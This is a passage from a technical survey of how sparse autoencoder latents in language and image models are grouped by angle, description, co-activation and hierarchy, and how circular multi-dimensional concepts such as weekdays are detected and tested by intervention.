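HDBSCAN left most latents ungrouped. In Gemma-2-2B, it labelled more than 90% of the latents in every layer as noise. In GPT-2 Small, it grouped at most about 35% of the latents, and it reached that share in only one layer. This is probably because most directions are so far apart that they form few dense regions. The researchers also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, with mixed results.

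The groups that did form were often easy to interpret. One in GPT-2 Small had 17 latents for compass directions, including "northern", "southern" and "western". Another had eight latents for days of the week and the word "yesterday". A third had five latents for different uses of the word "side".

It is less clear how to count them. The compass group could be one concept or at least four, depending on the level of detail, and the "side" group joins several meanings that share a word. Noise is a bigger problem. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 90% noise leaves more than 14,700 latents without a group. The total would be at least ten times larger if each of these counted as a separate concept than if they were all ignored.

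Joint firing can also be a sign that latents belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that some measures of joint firing recovered sets of latents that together cover one curve or surface, whereas decoder cosines did not.

### Grouping by written description

Descriptions give much larger groups, partly because short texts about loosely related things resemble each other. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, studied SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent, turned the descriptions into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model, and applied agglomerative clustering with cut-offs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The distribution of similarities in one layer of Pythia-70M shows how much the choice matters:

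| Cut-off | Pairs of descriptions at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10.4% |
| 0.30 | 32.6% |
| 0.20 | 70.4% |
| 0.15 | 86.0% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.15 means that about eight times as many pairs qualify for merging, so the same latents form fewer, broader groups. Gong and colleagues call the lower cut-offs stricter because they wanted latents from different groups to be clearly unrelated, but for counting concepts these cut-offs are laxer. According to earlier work that they cite, unrelated concepts have similarities between 0.05 and 0.30 in this embedding model, so a cut-off of 0.15 or 0.20 can merge unrelated descriptions.

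They also clustered the latents by direction, with a cut-off of 0.4. The vast majority of those groups contained a single latent. In the layer shown in the table, 85.5% of pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.1. The same cut-off links about one pair in ten when applied to descriptions, so it is not comparable across the two measures.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges latents by description in a map with several levels of detail instead of using a single cut-off. The paper demonstrates the tool on 36,864 latents from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini wrote each description from 16 passages.

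Concept Explorer builds its coarser levels by taking random walks between neighbouring descriptions. The latents that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and each landmark stands for the latents around it. A user can click on a landmark to see what it covers. One landmark covered 20 latents, which separated into programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators on the more detailed level. The user again chooses how many groups are visible, by setting the number of landmarks at each level.

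The case study gives examples but does not test how coherent the groups are overall. Some of the examples show a weakness of grouping by description. One latent in the group labelled "Programming, glyphs, and emojis" fires on file types such as "yaml", on the "M" in "M.V.P." and on the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Its description refers to these as "identifier-like tokens", which makes it look like a programming latent. A description that sounds coherent can hide that a latent mixes several ideas, and grouping then counts the mixture as one idea.

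### Hierarchies of latents

No single level of detail is correct, so some researchers build a hierarchy, with general concepts at the top and specific ones below. Agglomerative clustering already produces a tree if one records the order of the merges. But each branching point only marks where groups were merged, and there may be no latent for the general concept that their members share.

To build a hierarchy in which every node is a latent, researchers usually make one latent the parent of another if it fires on nearly all of the other's tokens. A latent for dogs, for example, should fire whenever a latent for corgis does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, show that this rule can pick parents that make no sense. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" fired whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. It fired only weakly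 on those political words, but the rule ignores how strongly a latent fires. Another latent, which fired on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, qualified as a parent of most of the more selective latents.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on direction. They train a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires, and take the probe's direction as the child's concept. The decoder directions of both the parent and the child must align with the probe's direction. The time latent fails this test as a parent of the political latent, but passes it as a parent of two latents that fire on more specific time expressions.

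Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the SAE by attaching a small SAE to each latent of a main one. The small SAE runs only when its parent latent fires, and at most one of its own latents fires at a time. For example, the parent latent adds the direction for "dog", and a child latent adds what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In an SAE for Gemma 2-2B, a latent for marriage had children for divorce, engagement and marriage, so counting every latent would count marriage twice. Every parent also has the same number of children, 16 or 64 depending on the version, regardless of how many varieties its concept has.

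The Tree SAE lets the number of children per parent vary. Each latent has a parent and can fire only when that parent fires. During training, the method moves unused latents to parents that need more children, but many latents still never fire.

Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE, including the design by Muchane and colleagues, on image models. For the five types without a built-in hierarchy, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity. They removed rarely active latents, small isolated trees and latents with a huge number of children. All the SAEs had about 6,140 latents. On CLIP, the resulting hierarchies looked very different:

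| Type of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Average children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, keeps the 64 largest firing values | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 |
| Sparsity penalty varies between blocks of latents | 974 | 168 | 15.8 |
| Nested dictionaries, where the first latents must also work alone | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 |
| Nested sparsity, where training uses several limits on how many latents fire | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 |
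| Matching pursuit, which picks latents one after another | 0 | 0 | – |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 |

The number of parents ranged from 0 to 1,372 across SAE designs, with the same images, the same image model and almost the same dictionary size. The image model also had a large effect. The standard SAE had 225 parents on CLIP, 124 on DINOv2 and 25 on Gemma 4, although the Gemma SAE worked on image patches instead of whole images. Counts were fairly stable between training runs on CLIP, so they mostly reflect the design rather than chance.

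Grandien and colleagues then checked whether the hierarchies made sense. A parent should be more general than its children, and they estimated a latent's generality by measuring how varied the images that made it fire were. The children should resemble each other. The parent should also fire at least as strongly as a child on average, and their strengths should rise together.

The standard SAE did well on generality and on the similarity of siblings, but poorly on firing. Parents were often weakly active when their children were strongly active. This is a milder form of feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one has taken over. In the built-in hierarchy, children fired with their parents by design, but they were usually no more specific than the parents, and many fired on images with no common theme. Muchane and colleagues had found sensible families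 on text, so this failure may not occur in language models. Only the nested-sparsity SAE had a hierarchy of substantial depth. One of its trees put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", probably because CLIP learns from captions.

Latents deeper in the tree were more redundant. The score for sibling similarity cannot detect this, since two identical latents would get the highest possible score. The researchers also divided the number of images on which two siblings both fired by the number on which at least one did. About 1,700 latents of the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP had a ratio above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The average ratio was 0.07 among top-level latents and 0.49 one level down. Anyone who counts the lower levels of such a tree will probably count many concepts more than once.

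### Whether superposition explains the groups

The simplest form of the superposition hypothesis does not predict groups, because it only requires feature directions to overlap as little as possible, regardless of which features end up close together. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this misses something important. If we knew every feature of a model and when each is active, we could build a new activation space in which every feature gets a random, nearly orthogonal direction. The list of features would still be complete, but days of the week would no longer lie in order around a circle, nor would related latents cluster on a UMAP plot. If the model uses the original arrangement, a list of features is not a full explanation.

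Apollo Research also raises the possibility that the clusters are a by-product of a space where distance reflects meaning. In such a space, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. A clustering method would find both groups even if the space were not built out of groups.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters such as verbs, names and sports, because overlap between directions can be useful when words occur together. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas" as well. In 81% of test samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction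 of that word. The months also formed a circle, because neighbouring months occur together more often.

Superposition can thus produce groups when features are correlated. Apollo Research had allowed for a version of the hypothesis that includes correlations, and these results make that version more plausible, at least for word clusters in a simple network. They don't cover every case, because Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative positions of American cities, using data in which no two cities were correlated, and it still arranged the cities as a map. Answering required their coordinates. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

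In the word experiment, the clusters became weaker when the network had 800 dimensions instead of 200, and reappeared when training penalized large weights. The network was compressing the same 10,000 words each time, so the number of groups a researcher finds by angle can change with a model's size and training even when the number of underlying features stays the same.

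## Grouping directions that fire together

Researchers can also group latents by how often they fire on the same text, without using their angles or descriptions. The result is again a count of the groups found, not of the concepts the model could store. The main difficulty is that latents can fire together without having related meanings.

### Building a co-activation matrix

A co-activation matrix has one row and one column for each latent. To fill it in, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and the SAE and record which latents fire on each unit of text. The entry for latents i and j is the number of units on which both fire. Each diagonal entry is the number of units on which that latent fires.

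The researcher has to choose a unit of text and a cut-off above which a latent counts as firing. The unit can be a token, a block of a few hundred tokens or a whole document. The choice of unit matters a great deal because latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" will rarely fire on the same token but will often fire in the same block. The cut-off is usually above zero, to exclude weak activity. Most of these matrices don't record how strongly a latent fires, but the co-activation formula of Suvorikova and colleagues uses the firing values.

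Raw counts of how often two latents fire together favour frequent latents. Suppose that, in a text of 1,000 tokens, latent A fires on 100 tokens and latent B fires on 50 of those. Latents C and D are unrelated but fire on 600 and 500 tokens, so by chance they fire together on 300. The raw count for C and D is six times higher than the count for A and B.

The usual remedy is to divide by a measure of how often the latents fire. The Jaccard index divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. For A and B this is 50 / (100 + 50 − 50) = 0.5. In the table, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens on which the first and second latents fire, n₁₂ is the number on which both fire, n₀ is the number on which neither fires, and N is the total number of tokens.

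| Measure | Formula | A and B | C and D (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | n₁₂ | 50 | 300 |
| Jaccard index | n₁₂ / (n₁ + n₂ − n₁₂) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Dice coefficient | 2n₁₂ / (n₁ + n₂) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Overlap coefficient | n₁₂ / (smaller of n₁ and n₂) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Simple matching | (n₁₂ + n₀) / N | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Phi coefficient | (N·n₁₂ − n₁n₂) / √(n₁n₂(N − n₁)(N − n₂)) | 0.69 | 0 |
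| Observed / expected | N·n₁₂ / (n₁n₂) | 10 | 1 |

Only the last two measures give the unrelated pair the score expected by chance. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it is 0 for independent latents however often they fire. Dividing the observed count by the expected one also corrects for chance, but it can exaggerate coincidences between rare latents. Two latents that each fire once, on the same token, would score 1,000. Simple matching counts tokens where neither latent fires as agreement, so two latents that each fire on 10 tokens and never together would score 0.98.

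The Jaccard index only partly corrects for frequency. For two independent latents, it is about 0.33 if each fires on half of all tokens, but about 0.005 if each fires on 1% of them. A low index may therefore simply reflect that the latents are rare. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treated a latent as having no counterpart in a standard dictionary if its best Jaccard index was below 0.1. To check for the effect of rarity, the researchers drew 20 random sets of activations for each latent, each the same size as the set on which the latent fired. These random sets routinely scored below 0.1 too, so rarity accounted for some of the apparent novelty.

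### Lobes for code, dialogue and scientific papers

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether latents that fire together also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 41 latents firing per token. They ran it on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection that includes code and scientific papers, taking at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cutting them into blocks of 256. They counted two latents as firing together if each had a firing value above 1 somewhere in the same block.

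They then applied spectral clustering to the co-occurrence scores, without using the decoder directions. This method treats the latents as a network with the scores as link strengths. It computes a few coordinates for each latent, so that strongly linked latents end up close together, and then groups the latents by those coordinates. The researcher sets the number of groups.

With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group mostly split into a group for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and a group for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups lobes, by analogy with regions of the brain. To label them, they ran 10,000 documents through the model and noted which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block of text. All five co-occurrence measures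 they tried (Jaccard, Dice, overlap, simple matching and phi) produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

Li and colleagues compared the lobes with the geometry of the directions in two tests. In the first, they also clustered the latents by decoder cosine and measured how well the two groupings agreed, using a score that corrects for chance agreement. The score was 954 standard deviations above the average they got after shuffling the labels of the cosine groups. In the second, they trained a simple classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest. It beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. The phi coefficient gave the closest match with geometry in both tests.

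Latents that fire together therefore tend to point in similar directions. The standard deviations show that this link isn't due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. With thousands of latents, even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from zero. The baselines are also lenient, because neither shuffled labels nor random directions preserve how often each latent fires. If frequency affects both a latent's direction and its lobe, it could account for some of the agreement.

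The link is also less reliable for small groups than for lobes of thousands of latents. Decoder cosine failed to recover the small sets of latents that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* recovered from joint firing. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared the eight latents that fire with each latent most often, relative to chance, with the eight nearest to it in direction. They tested how much each set helped to reconstruct later activations from earlier firing. The nearest latents helped more, and the ones that fire together were only slightly better than random latents with the same overlap in direction. The two sets are evidently not interchangeable, even if they are related.

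### Compositional and ambiguous groups

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for much smaller groups by counting how often two latents fired on the same token. They used SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 49,152 latents, and SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Because a few latents fired on very many tokens, they converted the counts to Jaccard indices. Many weak links remained, so they removed links below a cut-off, which they chose so that the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. This left many latents with no links, and the rest formed groups.

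The limit of 200 affects the number of groups, and a single unusual token can affect it too. In Gemma-2-2B, many latents fired together on the marker that opens every text. This linked them so strongly that the search produced a very high cut-off, and Clarke and colleagues had to exclude special tokens from the counts.

A different algorithm can put far more latents into groups. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models trained on gene activity in single cells. It scored each pair of latents by the logarithm of observed over expected co-activation, then used an algorithm that divides a network into densely linked communities. Each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which together covered at least 96% of the latents that ever fired. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but a community algorithm tends to put nearly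 every latent in a group, while a high cut-off leaves most of them ungrouped.

To interpret a group, Clarke and colleagues collected texts on which its latents fired and applied PCA to the firing values. They sorted many of the groups into two types.

In compositional groups, the combination of latents carries information that no single latent does. One group in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent fires on all of these phrases, and others fire for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and "almost all of" when it is weaker. In GPT-2 Small, the five latents in one group fire at different positions in the random-looking part of a web address, so their combined activity indicates roughly how far along a character is.

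Another group in GPT-2 Small has one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that fires alongside a day latent when the token has no space before the word. The eighth looks like a second "Tuesday" latent when examined alone, so a researcher who merged latents by description would probably have counted it as a duplicate. The group's firing values also form rings with the days in order.

In ambiguous groups, several latents fire because a word has several possible readings. One group covers uses of "how", with separate latents for degree ("how difficult this issue is") and for questions ("How did you guys meet?"). Activity spreads across several latents on a phrase such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Another group distinguishes possessives of named people or groups, generic people and inanimate objects. For possessives that fall between these categories,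 one latent gradually weakens as another strengthens.

The distinction between the two types depends on reading examples. Clarke and colleagues searched the Gemma groups of five to seven latents for interpretable cases, so their examples don't show how common either type is. The two types also have similar firing patterns. "Many of" activates a blend of "some of" and "all of", and "how I train you" similarly activates a blend of two uses of "how". A reader has to interpret the text to judge whether the blend expresses an intermediate meaning or uncertainty between meanings.

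Some of these groups may exist only because the dictionary is small. A larger dictionary can give a combination its own latent, as with the coloured shapes earlier. Consistent with this, the groups in GPT-2 Small became smaller as the dictionary grew, and a smaller fraction of latents belonged to any group. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that groups caused by ambiguity may behave differently, since a larger dictionary can give more readings their own latents.

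Grouping by co-occurrence can also leave out latents that clearly belong. A group for number words in Gemma-2-2B covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect all ten words and found a latent for "one" that was closer to the probe's direction than any latent in the group. It was missing because it rarely fired with the others. A group for the months in GPT-2 Small has no latent for "May", although the dictionary contains one. Counting isolated latents as separate concepts would therefore count "May" apart from the other months, even though it belongs with them in meaning.

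### Feature families in scientific abstracts

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build a hierarchy from co-activation. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 abstracts in astrophysics and 153,000 in machine learning. Each embedding is one vector for a whole abstract, so two latents co-occurred if they fired on the same abstract.

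O'Neill and colleagues built what they call feature families in several steps:

1. They kept only latents whose descriptions predicted well when they would fire.
2. They divided each co-occurrence count by how often one of the two latents fired, and dropped links below 0.1.
3. They kept the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop. This structure is a maximum spanning tree.
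4. They pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one, and read off families of a parent and its descendants.
5. They removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find narrower families, for three rounds in total, and discarded families that largely duplicated others.

Suppose a latent for galaxies fires on 1,000 abstracts, one for spiral galaxies on 200 and one for merging galaxies on 100. The galaxy latent fires whenever either of the others does, and the two narrower latents both fire on 20 abstracts. Dividing the number of abstracts each pair shares by the number the rarer latent fires on gives a link of 1 between the galaxy latent and each narrower latent, and 0.2 between the two narrower ones. All three links are above the cut-off, but they form a loop, so building the tree removes the weakest. The two narrower latents become children of the galaxy latent.

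If such families are real, parents should fire with their children much more often than the children fire with each other, which the first ratio in the table tests. Latents should also fire together more within families than across them, which the second ratio tests. Both columns give medians.

| Abstracts | Latents in the SAE | Parent–child relative to child–child | Within families relative to across | Share of latents in a well-described family |
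|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 41% |

The astrophysics families fit the expected pattern well. In the largest machine-learning SAE, however, children fired with each other almost as often as with their parent, which looks more like a loose cluster than a hierarchy. The procedure also creates some of the parent–child pattern itself, because it always makes the more frequent latent the parent, and frequent latents co-occur more with everything. In all six SAEs, fewer than half of the latents belonged to a family that a single description captured well, so families can't replace latents as the unit for a complete count.

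### Topic, grammar and document format

Latents often fire together because they relate to the same topic, even when they represent different concepts. For example, a latent for referees and one for penalties will fire in the same football reports. Luo and colleagues counted how often latents fired within 16 tokens of each other, relative to chance, and found groups for sports, clinical studies and family. These topics are sensible, but each contains many concepts.

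Grammar has a similar effect at the level of single tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) ran exam questions through Pythia-160M and compared tokens by which latents fired on them. With an SAE made of nested dictionaries, the tokens clustered clearly by part of speech and hardly at all by subject or by question. Two latents that both respond to nouns, or both to prepositions, can therefore often fire together whatever the words mean. This probably helps explain why several of Clarke and colleagues' clearest groups concern "of", "how" and the possessive apostrophe.

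Document format is a third cause. The lobes that Li and colleagues found correspond to types of document, and a lobe for dialogue contains latents for whatever people discuss in chat rooms. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) compared latents in GPT-2 Small by which tokens appear near each other where the latents fire most strongly. This grouped latents by heavy punctuation, language or script, and code-like templates. Clustering by decoder cosine did not recover these groups, so grouping by context can reveal shared format that grouping by direction misses.

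The unit of text affects which cause dominates. Counts over single tokens mostly reflect grammar and wording, while counts over blocks or documents reflect topic and format. Changing the unit can therefore change both the number of groups and the kind of directions in them.

### Controls that separate the causes

Frequency is the easiest cause of co-firing to rule out. One can use the phi coefficient, or take a latent and compare the latents that fire with it to random latents that fire equally often.

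Computing co-activation separately for each type of document tests whether document format explains why two latents fire together. Suppose half of 1,000 blocks are code and half are prose. Two latents never fire on prose, and each fires on half of the code blocks, independently of the other. Across all blocks, each latent fires on 250 and both fire on 125, which gives a phi coefficient of 0.33. Within the code blocks, phi is 0, so the latents fire together only because both respond to code. To test for grammar in the same way, one can count only tokens with the same part of speech.

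Luo and colleagues made shuffled text by joining sentences from different documents, which keeps the grammar of each sentence but breaks up the topic. Comparing this text with real documents separates what happens within a sentence from what continues through a document. After a single latent fired, later activations kept pointing partly in its direction, and this effect faded faster in the shuffled text than in real documents.

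*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes a similar comparison with longer chunks of text. It measures how often a latent fires in both of two adjacent chunks from one document, then subtracts the rate for pairs of length-matched chunks from different documents. If the rates were 6% and 1%, the 5-percentage-point difference would be due to something that chunks of the same document share. The same comparison for two different latents would show how much of their co-activation depends on the document, but not whether topic or format was responsible.

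Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of topic more directly. They took 256-token segments of exam questions in four subjects and followed each with a new document of exam questions, on either the same subject or a different one. Since both versions changed document and kept the same format, neither continuity nor format could easily explain a difference. The companions of latents that had fired in the first segment were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the gap lasted for up to 256 tokens. Random latents matched for frequency showed no gap. Topic is therefore a cause of co-activation, at least for these latents.

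Two latents can also seem connected because both fire with a third. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* controls for this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent i has a value sᵢ of 1 if it fires and −1 if it does not, and the probability of a whole pattern of firing is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents tend to fire together (positive) or exclude each other (negative), after accounting for all the others. If "referee" and "penalty" fire together only because both tend to fire with a general football latent, their coupling should be close to zero. But the method can correct only for causes that have a latent, so if the dictionary has no football latent, the topic can still produce a coupling between "referee" and "penalty".

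Intervening on a group of latents can show whether it affects the model's output, which co-activation alone cannot show. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) removed latents that fire in many unrelated contexts, then grouped the rest by co-activation. It switched off whole groups and measured how the model's predictions changed, and in other tests amplified a group unrelated to the prompt. Even a large effect does not show that the group is one concept, because switching off every latent for a topic would also change the predictions.

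## Recognising a group of directions that is one multi-dimensional concept

Some groups of latents together represent a single concept. The days of the week are the standard example. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle, so two coordinates are enough to tell which day it is. An SAE can only describe this circle with straight directions. It may have one latent for each day, or dozens that each cover a short stretch of the circle. Counting these latents separately overstates the number of concepts, so researchers need a way to recognise when a group of latents represents one concept.

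### Why a circle attracts many latents

Three latents 120° apart could reconstruct every point on a circle, because each point lies between two of them. But on a circle of radius 1, a point halfway between two latents needs both to fire at 1, so the firing values add up to 2. A latent pointing straight at that point would only need to fire at 1. That lowers the standard sparsity penalty, so training favours extra latents. With N evenly spaced latents, the largest sum for any point is 1/cos(180°/N):

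| Latents | Largest sum of firing values |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 1.04 |

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, saw this effect in small SAEs trained on points from a circle. The sparsity loss fell from 1.93 with two latents to about 1.27 with ten, which spread out around the circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version for activations spread evenly over a sphere. Adding another direction in a concept's subspace lowers the loss under the standard penalty, even if the SAE already has enough directions to reconstruct the concept exactly.

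SAEs that keep only the k largest firing values have no such penalty, but they can face a different limit. If only one latent can fire for the circle, N evenly spaced latents leave an error of up to sin(180°/N) times the radius. Keeping the error below 10% takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. The same paper proves that the number of latents needed for a concept with d dimensions is at least

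C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation, ε the permitted error, k the number of latents that may fire for the concept at once (fewer than d), and C a constant. This assumes that activations fill a continuous patch of the concept's subspace. If the model only ever used seven exact points, seven latents would reconstruct them perfectly.

### From a cluster of latents to a shape

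Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional concepts in four steps:

1. They clustered an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. For each cluster, they ran many activations through the SAE and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. This left the part of each activation that the cluster reconstructs. They skipped tokens on which no latent in the cluster fired.
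3. They applied PCA to these partial reconstructions and plotted pairs of successive components.
4. They tested whether each two-dimensional cloud of points could be broken up into simpler features.

Clustering by angle can group directions that form a circle, even if some of them are nearly opposite. If the days of the week form a regular heptagon, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, but days three steps apart have a cosine of −0.90. In practice, the days also share a component. The first PCA component of these clusters usually measured overall intensity, and the circle appeared in the second and third, so the full shape was closer to a cone. If the shared component is as long as the circle's radius, the cosines rise to 0.81 for neighbours, 0.39 for days two steps apart and 0.05 for days three steps apart. Although chaining can wrongly merge Monday with Christmas, here it would let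 a rule that links pairs with a cosine above 0.5 join all seven days through their neighbours.

### Testing whether the shape can be broken up

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions.

The first condition is separability, which means that the parts are statistically independent:

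p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b)

Their example is the latitude and longitude of places. The two often occur together, but they are two features if knowing one gives no information about the other.

The other condition is that the feature is a mixture of two sets of points that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

p(a, b) = w × p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) × p₂(a, b)

Here w is the share of points in the lower-dimensional set, and δ(b) means that b is exactly zero for those points. An example is a representation of dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis and only one breed is present at a time.

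Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. In two dimensions, they try 1,000 angles. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. It is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. With ε at 0.1, the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. A high S and a low M suggest a single multi-dimensional feature.

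If seven equally common days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, no rotation makes their coordinates independent. Independence would require the points to form a complete grid, and a grid on a circle can have at most four points because a line crosses a circle at most twice. The best band covers two of the seven days, so M is 0.29, compared with about 0.22 for a continuous ring. The separability test can split what a person would call one concept. If a model placed four equally common seasons at the corners of a square, S would be 0, because the square is equivalent to two independent yes-or-no features.

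In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the cluster for days had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475 in the plane of the circle. Engels and colleagues also ran the tests on artificial data, where one irreducible example had an S of 2.68 bits and an M of 0.18, and one reducible example had an S of 0.37 bits and an M of 0.64. Both scores for the days cluster fall between these, so the scores are better for ranking candidates than for deciding whether a candidate is irreducible.

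Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters in that layer by averaging each score over several planes and multiplying S by 1 − M. Days came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. With another way of combining the scores, days and years stayed near the top but months came 105th. The same search found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The researchers could not tell why they found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, the clustering may have missed others, or there may not be many.

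### Moving Monday to another point on the circle

A model might not use a circle that appears in a plot of its activations. Engels and colleagues therefore gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 respectively. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to do arithmetic on it.

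For the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear map from the activation on the day or month token to a position on a circle. They then changed that position to the one for a different day or month and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. If the circle carries the information, the model's answer should change to match the new position.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. It usually worked better than swapping only the five largest PCA components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token.

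The plane that came from clustering SAE latents also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving a day within this plane changed the gap between the original and new answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a map trained directly on the prompts. Lower values mean a stronger effect. The SAE plane transferred better to other layers. In layer 6, the layer-8 SAE plane gave −2.32, while the trained map from layer 8 gave 0.03.

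Engels and colleagues also placed activations at points inside and outside the circle that real prompts do not produce. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. In a separate test, activations for "very early" on a day shifted towards the previous day, and those for "very late" shifted towards the next.

### Joining latents by how they fire

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes three ways in which latents can cover such a shape. In capture, the same few latents fire for every day on the circle of days and act as coordinates for it. In shattering, each latent fires for only one part of the circle, so different days have different latents. Dilution is in between, with many partly overlapping latents and no small set that accounts for the whole circle.

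The researchers studied nine concepts, including days, years, temperature and colours, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each concept they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The explained variation levelled off only after the number of latents was well above the shape's number of dimensions, which points to dilution. For years, some latents fired on a particular last digit and others tracked the decade, so neither kind represents a year by itself.

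*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion post to the study by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example for temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

The researchers joined the pieces using the Ising couplings described earlier. They counted a strong coupling of either sign as a link, because latents on the same circle may fire together or exclude each other. They then used a community-finding algorithm to group the linked latents, and checked whether a few PCA components explained most of the variation in a group's firing values, as they should if the group covers a low-dimensional shape.

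They first tried this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and the groups matched the true shapes. In Llama, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and also found an unexpected scale for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They compared the Ising model with other measures on only three latents from each of three concepts, and simple conditional co-activation did about as well. The researchers regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents that take part in several concepts make the links less clear.

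They also tested whether the shapes affect behaviour by moving an activation step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

### Building the group into the SAE

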